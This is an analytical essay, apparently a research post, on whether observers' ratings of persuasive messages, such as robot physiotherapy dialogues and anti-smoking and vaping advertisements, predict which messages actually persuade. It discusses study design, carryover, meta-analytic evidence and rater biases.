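Comparison can also change what people pay attention to. In 1996, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, about $24 versus $20. People who saw both offered more for the bigger one, $27 versus $19. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number means little to them without another to compare it with, while a torn cover looks bad even on its own.

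Some features of a chatbot's replies are probably like the number of entries in a dictionary, which is hard to judge without a comparison. An observer who reads one dialogue may not care that the robot's face is marked as neutral throughout, but the same face may seem cold after a robot that smiles at the patient. The within-subject design would then show a difference that is real for people comparing robots but almost absent for a patient who meets only one. Comparison can even reverse the order of preference, as the dictionaries show.

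Ratings can also be hard to compare when each observer judges only one version. In 1999, Michael Birnbaum asked one group of people to rate how large the number 9 is on a scale from 1 to 10, and asked another group to rate 221. The average ratings were 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compare 9 with other single-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers, so the two groups used the scale differently. Observers might likewise judge a pushy robot against pushy salespeople and a gentle one against kind nurses. Their ratings would then not be comparable unless the same people judged both robots.

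The example of 9 and 221 is no longer good evidence that between-subject ratings are meaningless. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, found that the result comes from the original instructions and the 1–10 scale rather than from the different comparisons each number brings to mind. An agreement scale for a statement about a robot shouldn't cause the same confusion, because raters aren't using one number to rate another. They may still have different standards in mind.

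Greenwald makes the more general point that seeing only one version is also a context for a rating. That context is probably the better one for rating a persuasive robot, because a patient who refuses physiotherapy hears one robot, not five variants of it. However, someone choosing between two robots for patients will naturally want to compare them side by side.

### How much do these problems matter in practice?

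Clifford and colleagues ran six studies to test whether asking people the same thing more than once distorts the results. They compared designs with repeated measurements to the standard design, in which each person sees one version and answers once. The repeated designs tended to give the same results with much greater precision, and the researchers encouraged others to adopt them. Liu and Zhang cite a count of 83 peer-reviewed studies that used the article to justify a repeated design within four years of its publication, 33 of them within-subject.

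Only one of the six studies was within-subject, however. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a much larger test in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, giving 13,163 American adults from three survey panels six political experiments each. They randomly chose which experiments would use repeated measurements. Three of the experiments were within-subject, and in the other three, people answered before and after seeing a single version.

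Repeated measurement shrank the effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In the three within-subject experiments alone, the estimated reduction was 15% and not statistically significant. With the same number of people, repeated measurement also cut the standard error by about half overall, and by 51% to 69% in the within-subject experiments.

A design that is slightly wrong on average but much less noisy can still be the better choice. If repeated measurement shrinks the estimated effect by 20% and halves the standard error, its typical error is smaller than that of the one-version design unless the true effect is more than about 4.3 times the one-version design's standard error. An effect that large would be easy to detect anyway. Shrinking every difference by a fifth also doesn't change which of two versions scores higher, which is often all that researchers need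 to learn from a rating study. Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated designs for most purposes. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends them for "many practical research applications".

In the opioid clinic experiment, people said whether they would support a new clinic two miles from their home or a quarter of a mile away. One panel's result went strongly the other way, with the effect of distance 77% larger when people answered about both distances. This was the only within-subject experiment in which the versions differed in a number, so it is where we would expect an effect like the one Hsee found with dictionaries. But the change was −11% and +8% on the other two panels, and the 77% may well have been a fluke.

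These results are reassuring about surveys, but a rating study differs in important ways. Jordan and colleagues asked people for their own opinions on public policy in two versions, often with other questions in between, whereas the physiotherapy observers judged five versions of someone else's conversation in a row. The observers had more chances to compare and less reason to have a settled view beforehand. Pressure to be consistent probably shrinks effects in political surveys, but in a rating study it may be weaker than the temptation to mark one robot down because the previous one was better.

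Kim and Cappella's work on anti-smoking messages is closer to the task of rating a robot. In seven studies, adult smokers each rated several messages, and a message's position in the sequence had little or no effect on its rating. This is good evidence that boredom and practice are not serious problems, at least for short messages, but it is weaker evidence about contrast. When varied advertisements appear in random order, a given message follows a strong one about as often as a weak one, so any contrast effects average out. Contrast is more likely to affect ratings in a study of five robots that all talk to the same patient, and a position test would not detect it if it raised the ratings of better robots and lowered those of worse ones.

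Carryover seems to threaten the physiotherapy findings less than the small number of dialogues does. Reading all five dialogues may have led raters to exaggerate or understate the differences between them. But even perfect ratings of those five would not show how other dialogues from the same prompts would have been rated.

### A persuaded patient cannot start again

Vonschallen and colleagues say that a within-subject design would be unrealistic for real interactions, because people would find it tiring and confusing to face the same decision repeatedly with slightly different robots. The more basic obstacle is that a patient persuaded by the first robot is no longer reluctant when the second one arrives, whereas the fictional patient is reluctant at the start of every scenario.

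Liu and Zhang's formula shows how much carryover distorts the result. Suppose that a message raises patients' willingness to attend by 2 points and that the effect lasts. Half the patients hear the message first and a plain greeting later, and the other half hear the greeting first. At the first measurement, the message group is 2 points ahead. At the second, everyone has heard the message, so both groups are equally willing. The pooled estimate is the average of the two differences, 1 point, which is half the true effect. Carryover is a nuisance in a rating study, but here it is the lasting persuasion that the study is trying to measure, so the error grows the longer the message works.

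Waiting until the effect wears off would solve this problem only for messages whose effects are temporary, and researchers studying motivation would normally want the effects to last. Waiting also can't undo what a patient has learned about physiotherapy by going to a session in the meantime.

Measuring people before and after the conversation recovers part of the lost power. Each person still gets only one version, or none, and chance decides which. The researcher then uses the first measurement to predict the second, so that stable differences between people count for less. If *r* is the correlation between the two measurements, the variance of the difference between two groups of *n* becomes

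*variance of the difference, adjusted for the first measurement = 2σ²(1 − r²)/n*

With an *r* of 0.8, the number of people in the earlier example falls from 196 to about 71. The formula gives a 40% reduction in standard error for that *r*, which fits well with Jordan and colleagues' three before-and-after experiments, where the standard error was 31% to 48% lower than with a single measurement.

But asking people for their view first may make them less willing to change it. Effects in the before-and-after experiments were 21% smaller on average. They were 54% smaller among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed and only 2% smaller among the rest, as we would expect if some people remember their first answer and stick to it. Jordan and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the message itself affects who reports correctly. Putting more questions between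 the two measurements did not reduce the problem, and if anything made it slightly worse. Some outcomes also cannot be measured beforehand. A researcher can ask how willing a patient is to attend today's session before the robot speaks, but can observe attendance only afterward.

Another option is to give each person a new topic for each conversation. Somebody might discuss foreign aid with one chatbot and a new clinic with another, with topics randomly assigned to chatbots. The second chatbot then doesn't have to work on an opinion the first has already changed. Some people are easier to persuade than others on almost anything, and comparing each person's two conversations removes that difference. The gain is likely to be smaller than for ratings, because a person who changes their mind about foreign aid may not do so about the clinic. If the correlation between the two changes is only 0.1,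 the between-subject design needs 2.2 times as many people, almost entirely because each person has one conversation instead of two.

New topics don't prevent all carryover. A participant who notices the first chatbot make a mistake may distrust the second, even on a different topic. Topics also vary in how firmly people hold their views, so a study with two topics has the same weakness as a study with two dialogues. It needs many more topics before anyone can conclude much from it about chatbots in general. A robot with a single task, such as getting a patient to go to physiotherapy, may have no suitable second topic.

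## Are the messages people rate highest the ones that persuade most?

Researchers can test whether ratings predict persuasion by asking some people to rate a set of messages and measuring how much the same messages persuade others. If the highest-rated messages also persuade most, researchers can use ratings alone in later studies.

Health communication researchers have tested this for longer than anyone else, usually to help campaigns choose which messages to run. A campaign may have drafted ten anti-smoking advertisements but can afford to broadcast only three. Piloting all ten would be slow and expensive (National Communication Association, 2013), so planners often ask smokers how convincing they find each one.

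### People who give high ratings tend to change

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) wrote in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* that researchers had assumed ratings were valid without demonstrating it. They combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude toward what it recommended.

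This figure is corrected for attenuation, meaning it estimates what the correlation would be if both questionnaires had no measurement error. If each questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8, so that a fifth of the variation in its scores was error, the correlation in the raw data would be about 0.33.

Such a correlation could arise because convincing messages change attitudes, or because people who already agree with a message find it convincing. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, tested both directions. They compared statistical models in four data sets, two about fear appeals and two about a total of 13 public service announcements. Models in which ratings influenced persuasion fit the data better than models in which persuasion influenced ratings. A fifth study, an experiment with 119 people and two announcements, had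 the same result. This is useful support, but comparing models provides only weak evidence of causal direction when researchers measure everything at about the same time.

Studies that measure the outcome later are more convincing. Noar, Barker, Bell and Yzer found six that recorded smokers' ratings of anti-smoking messages and then followed the smokers over time. On average, the ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with later intentions to quit and 0.20 with quitting behaviour. A correlation of 0.20 would arise if, for example, 60% of the smokers who gave high ratings later tried to quit, compared with 40% of those who gave low ratings. *Perceived Effectiveness of Cessation Advertisements* (Davis, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2013) found a similar link in a survey that followed smokers over time, and concluded that campaigns could use ratings to test television advertisements in advance.

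### Picking the winner 58% of the time

In 2018, O'Keefe collected 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion, and counted how often the better-rated message was also the more persuasive one. It was in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance.

"Not significantly different" is compatible here with a wide range of true rates. Treating the 151 pairs as independent coin tosses gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 66%, and a p-value of about 0.05 if the rounded 58% stands for 88 pairs or 0.07 if it stands for 87. The pairs are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A study with three messages supplies three pairs, and if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the evidence against guessing weaker, than this test suggests.

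We can convert the percentage into a message-level correlation, *r*, which makes it easier to interpret. Suppose that ratings and effects both follow a bell curve across messages. For two messages drawn at random,

*chance that the better-rated message is also more persuasive = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π*

where the arcsine is in radians. The formula comes from geometry. Two quantities with correlation *r* behave like two axes at an angle whose cosine is *r*, and a pair of messages is like an arrow pointing in a random direction. The ratings and effects disagree when the arrow points forwards along one axis and backwards along the other, which happens more often the wider the angle. If *r* is 0 the axes are at right angles and the chance of agreement is one half. If *r* is 1 they coincide and agreement is certain.

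Agreement of 58% corresponds to an *r* of about 0.25. The confidence interval of 50% to 66% corresponds to an *r* between 0 and about 0.48, so O'Keefe's result is compatible with ratings being anywhere from useless to moderately useful for choosing messages.

O'Keefe found that when the difference in ratings was statistically significant, or larger than the median difference, accuracy rose to between 64% and 67%, significantly better than chance. This is roughly what we should expect if ratings are weakly informative throughout. With an *r* of 0.25, ratings should agree with actual persuasiveness about 63% of the time in the half of the pairs with the biggest rating differences, and about 53% of the time in the other half.

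However, O'Keefe also ranked the messages within each of 35 studies by rating and by effect, and the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05. This can be consistent with 58% accuracy. In a study with only two messages, the rankings either match or are reversed, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1. If every study had two messages and ratings were right 58% of the time, the true average correlation would be 0.16, but the average of 35 studies would have a standard error of about 0.17, so a result of −0.05 would not be surprising.

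Advertising researchers have found something similar. *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* compared ways of predicting which of two advertisements more people would remember the next day, although recall is a poor substitute for persuasion. Copy testing, in which researchers try advertisements out on consumers before launch, was right for 59% of pairs, and expert judgement for 55%. A checklist of persuasion principles was right for 75%, so the results were at least partly predictable.

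### How noise makes good ratings look bad

O'Keefe's 58% is how often ratings agreed with *measured* effects. If one group in a study happened to contain more stubborn people, the less persuasive message might appear to work better, and correct ratings would then count as mistakes.

To see how much this matters, suppose that true effects vary across messages with a standard deviation of τ, expressed in standard deviations of the outcome, and that *n* people receive each message. Then

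*apparent correlation = true correlation × √(τ² / (τ² + 1/n))*

Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, reviewed experiments on public health messages to estimate how much their effects differ. Their best guess was that the average message shifts people by 0.10 standard deviations and that the spread across messages is 40% of this, so τ is 0.04. They stress that the evidence on the spread is thin. Putting it into the two formulas gives these figures:

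| People who receive each message | Apparent accuracy of perfect ratings | Apparent accuracy if the true correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 54% |
| 200 | 66% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 89% | 66% |

With 50 people per message, ratings that ranked every message perfectly would appear to be right only 59% of the time. With 200 people per message, a fairly good true correlation of 0.5 between ratings and actual persuasiveness would produce the figure that O'Keefe found.

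Messages may differ by more than this, however. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, cite a collection of 206 effect sizes from meta-analyses of persuasion, with a median correlation of 0.11, equivalent to a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two messages. This is still small, but an experiment with 100 people per message would correctly identify the more persuasive one about 94% of the time. If O'Keefe's pairs differed by that much, noise would explain very little of the poor result, and inaccurate ratings would explain most of it.

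Noise pulls measured accuracy towards 50% however well ratings really work, so 58% is probably an underestimate. We can't tell by how much without knowing how much the messages really differed in persuasiveness. Noise can make a useful measure look poor, but a poor result in noisy data is not evidence that the measure was useful.

Even a weak message-level correlation could be useful, because ratings are cheap to collect. If *r* is 0.25 and the spread of effects is 40% of the average, the better-rated of two messages will be about 6% more effective than one picked at random, and the best-rated of ten about 15% more effective. If *r* is zero, choosing by ratings brings no benefit. In an example from Tappin and Hewitt, a campaign with $105,000 spends $2,675 of it on an experiment to choose between two messages, and the chosen message is 10% more effective than average. The campaign then changes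 the attitudes of about 2,500 more people than it would have without the experiment. The experiment measures effects, not ratings, but any method that improved the choice as much would bring the same benefit.

### A correlation of 0.96 and exactly the wrong order

Supporters of ratings can cite the correlations of 0.41, 0.26 and 0.20, which all seem to contradict O'Keefe's result. O'Keefe replied in 2020 that these are individual-level correlations, so they don't answer the planner's question.

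O'Keefe showed the difference with invented scores for three messages, each given to four different people. The first number in each pair is the person's rating of the message, and the second measures how persuaded they were.

| Message | Scores of the four people | Average rating | Average persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 48; 62, 58; 72, 68; 82, 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50, 50; 60, 60; 70, 70; 80, 80 | 65 | 65 |
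| C | 78, 82; 68, 72; 58, 62; 48, 52 | 63 | 67 |

Across the twelve people, the correlation between rating and persuasion is 0.96. People who gave ratings in the 80s were highly persuaded, and those who gave ratings around 50 were not. But message A has the highest average rating and the lowest average persuasion, while message C has the lowest average rating and the highest average persuasion. Across the three messages, the correlation between average rating and average persuasion is −1, so a planner who trusted the ratings would choose the least persuasive message.

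The arithmetic shows how little the messages contribute to the first correlation. The variation in the ratings, measured as the sum of squared distances from the overall average, is 1,532. Differences between people who received the same message account for 1,500 of this, and differences between the messages account for only 32. The same is true of the persuasion scores. Within each message, ratings and persuasion rise together perfectly, and between messages they move in opposite directions, so

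*individual-level correlation = (1,500 − 32) / 1,532 = 0.96*

If the messages had been in the right order, the minus sign would be a plus and the individual-level correlation would be 1. Reversing the whole ranking lowers it only to 0.96. People's answers are far less tidy in real data, so there would be no realistic chance of working out the order of the messages from a correlation like this.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, calls the mistake an example of the atomistic fallacy, drawing conclusions about groups from a pattern among the individuals in them. The article also gives a real case in which a pattern among people did not hold across messages. One researcher found that people who felt more shame intended to give more to charity, but when the same researcher compared messages that aroused different amounts of shame, the amount made no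 difference to people's intentions.

The mistake is easy to make, and O'Keefe made it himself in a 2018 review. He wrote that a strong correlation in data combined across messages would show that ratings were a good guide to the messages. Two years later, he quoted this passage as a particularly clear example of the error.

Some of the studies that researchers cite in support of ratings could not have compared messages. In one study of HIV testing, everybody saw the same three advertisements and booklet. In another, by Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz, each smoker saw four advertisements from a set of 100 and only then reported an intention to quit, so nobody could tell which of the four was responsible. But because each smoker's four advertisements were chosen at random, the second design might still allow a noisy test of individual messages. Researchers could check whether smokers who saw advertisements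 that other people had rated highly were more inclined to quit afterward.

### Who gives the high ratings?

O'Keefe also suggests why the individual-level correlation is usually positive. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find anti-smoking advertisements convincing, while a committed smoker may find them stupid. Six months later, the first smoker is more likely to have quit. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the advertisements had no effect on anyone.

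Plenty of evidence shows that people's existing views affect their ratings. Smokers who want to quit, or have tried before, tend to rate anti-smoking messages higher, and people who have had the HPV vaccine rate messages about it higher than people who have not. Duke and colleagues (2015), in *Youth's Awareness of and Reactions to The Real Cost*, studied an American government campaign against youth smoking. Non-smokers who firmly ruled out smoking gave its advertisements an average of 4.05 out of 5, while those more open to smoking gave them 3.87. This difference of 0.18 was about as large as the difference between the best-rated and worst-rated of the four advertisements, which scored 4.08 and 3.91.

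This explanation weakens the argument for ratings, but it doesn't show that ratings rank messages wrongly. As with the favourable observers in the physiotherapy study, a few extra points for every message don't affect the comparison, as long as each message gets a similar mix of raters. The ranking is at risk only if people who are ready to change prefer different messages from people who are not.

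O'Keefe concludes that individual-level correlations are irrelevant to choosing messages. The example proves that they can't guarantee the right order, but "irrelevant" may be slightly too strong. If finding a message convincing causes people to change, as Dillard, Shen and Vail argue, then we have some reason to expect a message that more people find convincing to persuade more people, other things being equal. But messages usually differ in other ways too. An offer to walk a patient to physiotherapy may work because it removes an obstacle, whether or not anyone finds it convincing as an argument. We would have to compare messages to learn how often such differences outweigh the advantage of being found convincing.

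### The replies to O'Keefe

Joseph Cappella, a communication researcher who has done much of the work on rating anti-smoking messages, wrote one of three replies to O'Keefe's 2018 review in the same journal. He argued that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure. The case for reliability and efficiency is strong, since Kim and Cappella found that about 25 ratings per message give a usable average. But a stable average can still be wrong about which message changes people, so validity needs separate evidence.

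Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, pointed to campaigns that had worked. The Real Cost is a campaign of this kind. Its planners used ratings in developing its advertisements, and evaluations suggest that it stopped a substantial number of young people from starting to smoke. This shows that a campaign can choose advertisements with the help of ratings and succeed. To show that the ratings contributed, researchers would also need to know how the rejected advertisements would have done. If all the candidates were good, the planners could have chosen at random and still succeeded.

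Noar, Barker and Yzer pointed out that studies differ widely in their measures and designs. One review of research on tobacco campaigns found 126 different rating measures in 75 studies. If some measures predict persuasion well and others badly, an average over all of them will understate how well the good ones predict it. This is a fair objection to applying the 58% figure to all ratings, and the wording of the questions probably matters. But it doesn't identify a measure that would score much higher, and a researcher using an untested questionnaire can't assume that it is one of the good ones.

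Supporters have since pointed out that even a large, well-funded campaign may test only a few messages at a time, so a message-level correlation from one campaign would be based on a handful of points. A single study can't reasonably be expected to settle the matter. But the remedy is to combine message comparisons from many studies, as O'Keefe did. Combining individual-level correlations leaves the original problem in place.

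Better individual-level evidence comes from a study that followed 1,128 young people through five surveys about The Real Cost, roughly eight months apart, and used a model that removes stable differences between people. When someone's ratings rose, that person tended to hold stronger beliefs about the harms of smoking at the next survey. Stronger beliefs were also followed by higher ratings. The link is therefore harder to attribute entirely to some people always being more receptive than others. But the researchers averaged each person's ratings across all the advertisements they had rated, so the result can't show which advertisement worked best.

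None of these arguments provides the message-level evidence that O'Keefe asked for. A campaign's success comes closest, since it concerns the messages' effects, but there is no comparison with lower-rated messages.

### One trial, one comparison

*Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either vaping prevention advertisements from The Real Cost or control videos. Participants watched three videos at each of three visits, rated them, and reported how open they were to vaping. They answered the question about vaping again at a fourth visit.

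The advertisements got higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and the adolescents who had watched them were less open to vaping at the fourth. *Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents* (Noar et al., 2022), which reports the trial's main results, found that these adolescents also had stronger beliefs about the harms of vaping and less positive attitudes towards it. Because the adolescents were randomly assigned, we can be confident that the advertisements caused these differences. This is message-level evidence, since the set of videos with higher ratings was also the more persuasive set.

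This is only one comparison, and guessing would have got it right half the time. It was also an easy one. *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes* (2026), a systematic review, describes the control videos as black text on a white screen, read out by a narrator, with neutral information on subjects such as definitions and farming. Any useful rating scale could tell these from professional advertisements against vaping. A campaign planner has to choose between two professional advertisements, whose ratings and effects are likely to differ much less.

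The trial did include a comparison closer to that choice. Some adolescents watched advertisements about damage to health, and others watched advertisements about addiction. If the better-rated theme had also reduced openness to vaping more, that would have been further evidence from a more demanding test. Ma and colleagues instead base their case on the difference between all the advertisements, taken together, and the control videos.

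Their other results are at the individual level. Ratings at the first visit predicted openness to vaping at all four visits. This fits their explanation, but it could also mean that adolescents who already disliked vaping gave higher ratings. They also found that one type of rating, of the message's effect on the viewer, statistically accounted for the whole effect of the advertisements, a result called full mediation. For this type, adolescents might rate whether a message discourages them from vaping, which is close to measuring the outcome itself. Random assignment determined which videos an adolescent watched but not how the adolescent rated them, so other differences between adolescents could explain the link between rating and outcome.

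Ma and colleagues suggest fairly cautiously that ratings may be useful for selecting messages. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), a study that used ratings to compare advertisements tailored to people's characteristics, describes O'Keefe's objection and then cites the trial as evidence against it. This goes too far, because the trial shows that ratings can distinguish advertisements from neutral information, but not whether they can distinguish a tailored advertisement from an untailored one on the same subject.

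### Where the accuracy is lost

O'Keefe's later paper, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared 317 studies to see whether the message that did better on one outcome also did better on another. Differences in attitude pointed in the same direction as differences in behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%), and differences in intention did so in 102 of 109 (94%). If ratings are a poor guide to which message works, then, it is unlikely to be because behaviour is hard to predict from anything people report in a survey.

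Even allowing for chance, these figures are well above 58%. Treating the comparisons as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 70% to 89% for attitudes and 87% to 97% for intentions. Both are entirely above the 50% to 66% interval for ratings.

The gap between 58% and 82% is probably somewhat exaggerated. When a study measures attitudes and behaviour in the same people, a message that happens to go to a more persuadable group will be followed by more change in both, so the two outcomes will agree even though both are misleading. This chance agreement doesn't arise when ratings come from a separate panel. The reviews also cover different sets of messages, which could explain some of the gap.

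Only a lot of exaggeration would remove the gap, however. Most of the accuracy seems to be lost between rating a message and changing one's mind, and much less between changing one's mind and changing one's behaviour. The AI petition experiment is an exception, but in general a planner who wants a shortcut will do much better with a randomised test of attitudes or intentions than with ratings.

The randomised test needs far more people than ratings do. To detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between two messages with 80% power, it needs about 320 people per message, while 25 or so raters can give a message a usable average rating. If the difference is nearer to 0.06, which is typical under Tappin and Hewitt's best guess, the test needs almost 5,000 people per message. A planner with ten drafts and a small budget may reasonably use ratings to discard the worst and run the experiment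 on the few that remain.

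## Why might an observer misjudge what would move someone else?

If the better-rated of two messages is the more persuasive one only about 58% of the time, ratings probably reflect other things besides persuasiveness. The wording of the question can affect them, and so can the rater's opinions, circumstances and feelings about AI. Not all of these influences matter to someone choosing between messages. If we treat a rating as persuasiveness plus a bias, with both on the same scale, then for messages A and B

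*difference in ratings = difference in persuasiveness + (bias for A − bias for B)*

A bias that affects both messages equally cancels out when they are compared, as the extra points from favourable observers did in the physiotherapy study. A bias that favours one message can rank the wrong message first if it exceeds the real difference between them, which is often small. Experiments can distinguish the two cases by testing for an *interaction*, meaning here that changing the question, the rater or the label also changes the gap between the messages.

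### "Convincing" to whom?

Raters can agree that a message is convincing without saying whom it would convince. In *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard and Ye (2008) studied whom raters had in mind, using 155 students and 100 people from the wider community. Most raters thought of more than one person or group, and these varied from message to message. The more people or groups they had in mind, the higher their ratings.

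This bias can change how raters rank messages. An appeal about health and independence could apply to almost anyone, so a rater may think of several people it would suit. An offer to walk one patient to an afternoon session suits only that patient, so it could get a lower rating even if it is exactly what the patient needs.

Campaigns had relied on such ratings for years when Yzer, LoRusso and Nagler (2015) pointed out in *On the Conceptual Ambiguity Surrounding Perceived Message Effectiveness* that very little conceptual work lay behind them. Researchers at the University of North Carolina (UNC) have since tried to make the question more specific. An older scale has six statements about the message, for example that it is "powerful", "informative" or "convincing". The UNC scale has three statements about the message's effect on the rater. People mark how far they agree that it puts them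 off smoking, makes smoking seem unpleasant and worries them about the health effects of smoking.

The researchers call answers to the first kind of statement *message perceptions* and answers to the second kind *effects perceptions*. They expected effects perceptions to predict behaviour better because a measure usually predicts behaviour best when it is as specific as the behaviour itself.

People answer the two scales very similarly. When the UNC researchers tested their scale on 999 American adults, its correlation with the older one was 0.84. But this correlation is across people, so it doesn't show that the scales would rank a set of messages in the same order.

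Baig, Noar and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, compared the scales in a trial with 703 smokers. For three weeks, the smokers carried cigarette packs with messages either about toxic chemicals in smoke or about litter. At the last visit, they rated the messages and reported their behavior over the past week. The scales correlated at 0.82, so the researchers put both in one statistical model to see what each added beyond the other.

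Effects perceptions were associated with stubbing out a cigarette early (β = 0.36), forgoing one (0.53) and trying to quit (0.66), while message perceptions were associated with paying attention to the message (0.82). After adjustment for effects perceptions, smokers with more positive message perceptions were less likely to have tried to quit (−0.35). Baig and colleagues warn that this odd result may be an artifact of including two such similar measures in one model.

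The advantage of effects perceptions is probably real, but this trial may exaggerate it. The smokers rated the messages and reported their behaviour at the same visit, so someone who had just tried to quit might have said the message discouraged them from smoking partly for that reason. A second analysis of the trial, *Message perceptions and effects perceptions as proxies for behavioral impact* (2021), has the same weakness. It found that effects perceptions statistically accounted for the messages' impact on six outcomes, including quit attempts, while message perceptions did so for none. In a separate experiment with 543 adolescents, Noar, Rohde and Prentice-Dunn (2020) also found that message perceptions did not improve predictions of beliefs, attitudes and intentions about vaping.

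The randomised trial of vaping prevention advertisements described earlier gives a better idea of how wording affects the comparison between messages, because it used both kinds of question:

| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Message perceptions | Effects perceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements about damage to health | 4.32 | 3.99 |
| Advertisements about addiction | 4.23 | 3.80 |
| Neutral videos | 4.03 | 2.91 |

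Plain text about how vaping products are made scored above 4 on the older scale, presumably because it was informative. The UNC questions separated it much more clearly from the advertisements. The order was the same on both scales, however, and the health advertisements did only very slightly better on the outcome itself, openness to vaping. Adolescents who saw them afterwards averaged 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.21 for those who saw the addiction advertisements, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.445).

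Question wording is most likely to change how messages rank when one message is better as information and another is better at provoking a reaction. Thomas and colleagues' nutritionist message, for example, ranked first of five for quality but fourth for effectiveness. Researchers still use both kinds of wording. In 2026, *Perceived impact of mass media campaign messages on smoking and mental health* used the six older statements. *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use*, from the same year, used the UNC statements for some messages and an item on whether the message "will motivate people to quit" for others. The two studies' scores for "perceived effectiveness" can't be compared directly.

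The UNC wording is also written for raters whom the message is meant to persuade. A non-smoker can agree that an advertisement "discourages me from wanting to smoke" even though they had little or no desire to smoke. An observer of a robot and a patient has the same difficulty, which is why Vonschallen and colleagues had to add "If I were in this position".

### Judging oneself and judging others

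In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison suggested that people expect the media to influence others more than themselves. Researchers call this the third-person effect, and many studies have found it. It could arise because people overestimate the media's influence on others or underestimate its influence on themselves.

Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, tested these explanations in three studies. To compare perceived change with measured change, they asked people to report their own attitudes and estimate other people's, before and after persuasion, and to recall what those attitudes had been. People underestimated how much their own attitudes had changed, or would have changed, but did not overestimate the change in others.

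This is a problem for questions about "me", because answering them requires the judgement that people got wrong. But if people underestimate their own change by about the same amount for every message, the messages will still be in the right order even though every score is too low.

The bias varies with the type of message, though. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, reanalysed studies of advertising. For undesirable messages, people thought others were more influenced than themselves, by 0.83 standard deviations on average. For desirable messages, such as non-profit advertisements, they thought they were more influenced than others, by 0.47. People apparently find it embarrassing to admit that an advertisement swayed them if it was a bad one, but flattering if it was good.

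Whether people are asked about themselves or about others could change which of two messages they rate as more effective. Suppose they rate a desirable and an undesirable message both ways. If the two averages above apply and the standard deviations are similar, the desirable message's lead will be 0.47 + 0.83 = 1.30 standard deviations larger in the ratings about themselves, which could easily reverse the order. The average for desirable messages is less certain, because it comes from only 7 results and the original meta-analyses had not found the effect. In a second set of 33 results, all for public service announcements, it was only 0.16, and Moser and colleagues had first excluded some studies for methodological problems.

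This bias should mostly cancel out when people compare two anti-smoking advertisements, because both are about equally respectable. It matters more when researchers compare persuasive tactics. An observer may readily agree that a robot's kindness would have worked, but be reluctant to admit the same of a robot that uses guilt or exaggerates the dangers of staying in bed. Ratings might then make manipulation look less effective than it is. This is worth testing by asking one group about themselves and another about the patient.

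People also expect themselves to behave better than they do. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes studies in which people predicted how they and their peers would act in a situation that an equivalent group then faced. They predicted their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own, about which they were "wildly optimistic". In one large psychology class, 90% of the students eligible to vote in an upcoming US presidential election said they would.

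Going to physiotherapy is similarly virtuous, so observers probably agree too readily that they would have gone. This is consistent with Douglas and Sutton's result, because people can underestimate how much a message changes them and still overestimate how likely they are to do the right thing, especially if they believe they would have done it anyway. Because every version of the robot recommends the same session, this optimism should raise all the ratings by a similar amount.

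Differences in circumstances are harder to dismiss. The observer of the physiotherapy scenario does not have a sore knee or a long history of painful sessions, and the force of some arguments depends on these more than others. *An experimental study of messages communicating potential harms of electronic cigarettes* collected ratings of four messages from 2,249 people. Average perceived effectiveness ranged from 5.7 for a message about the tobacco industry to 6.7 for one about formaldehyde. The gaps between the messages depended on whether the raters used e-cigarettes (p < 0.01). There was no such interaction for how informative the messages seemed or for the negative emotions they aroused. Users and non-users therefore disagreed more about how well particular messages would work than about what the messages were like. An interaction can come from wider or narrower gaps without any change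 in order, but it does mean that the bias is not equal for every message.

In *Targeted Versus Nontargeted Communication About Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems*, three groups of smokers each rated a message aimed at their own group and two general ones. One group rated the targeted message as more effective than the general ones, another rated it as less effective, and the third saw no difference. A panel drawn from the first group could therefore recommend targeted messages for the second, which rated them as less effective.

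In the group that disliked its targeted message, people who read it also had weaker intentions to quit than people who read a general one. In the group that preferred its targeted message, intentions did not differ between readers of the two messages. Asking the intended audience seems to help identify a less effective message, but their preference for a message doesn't prove that it changes them more.

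### Raters who already agree

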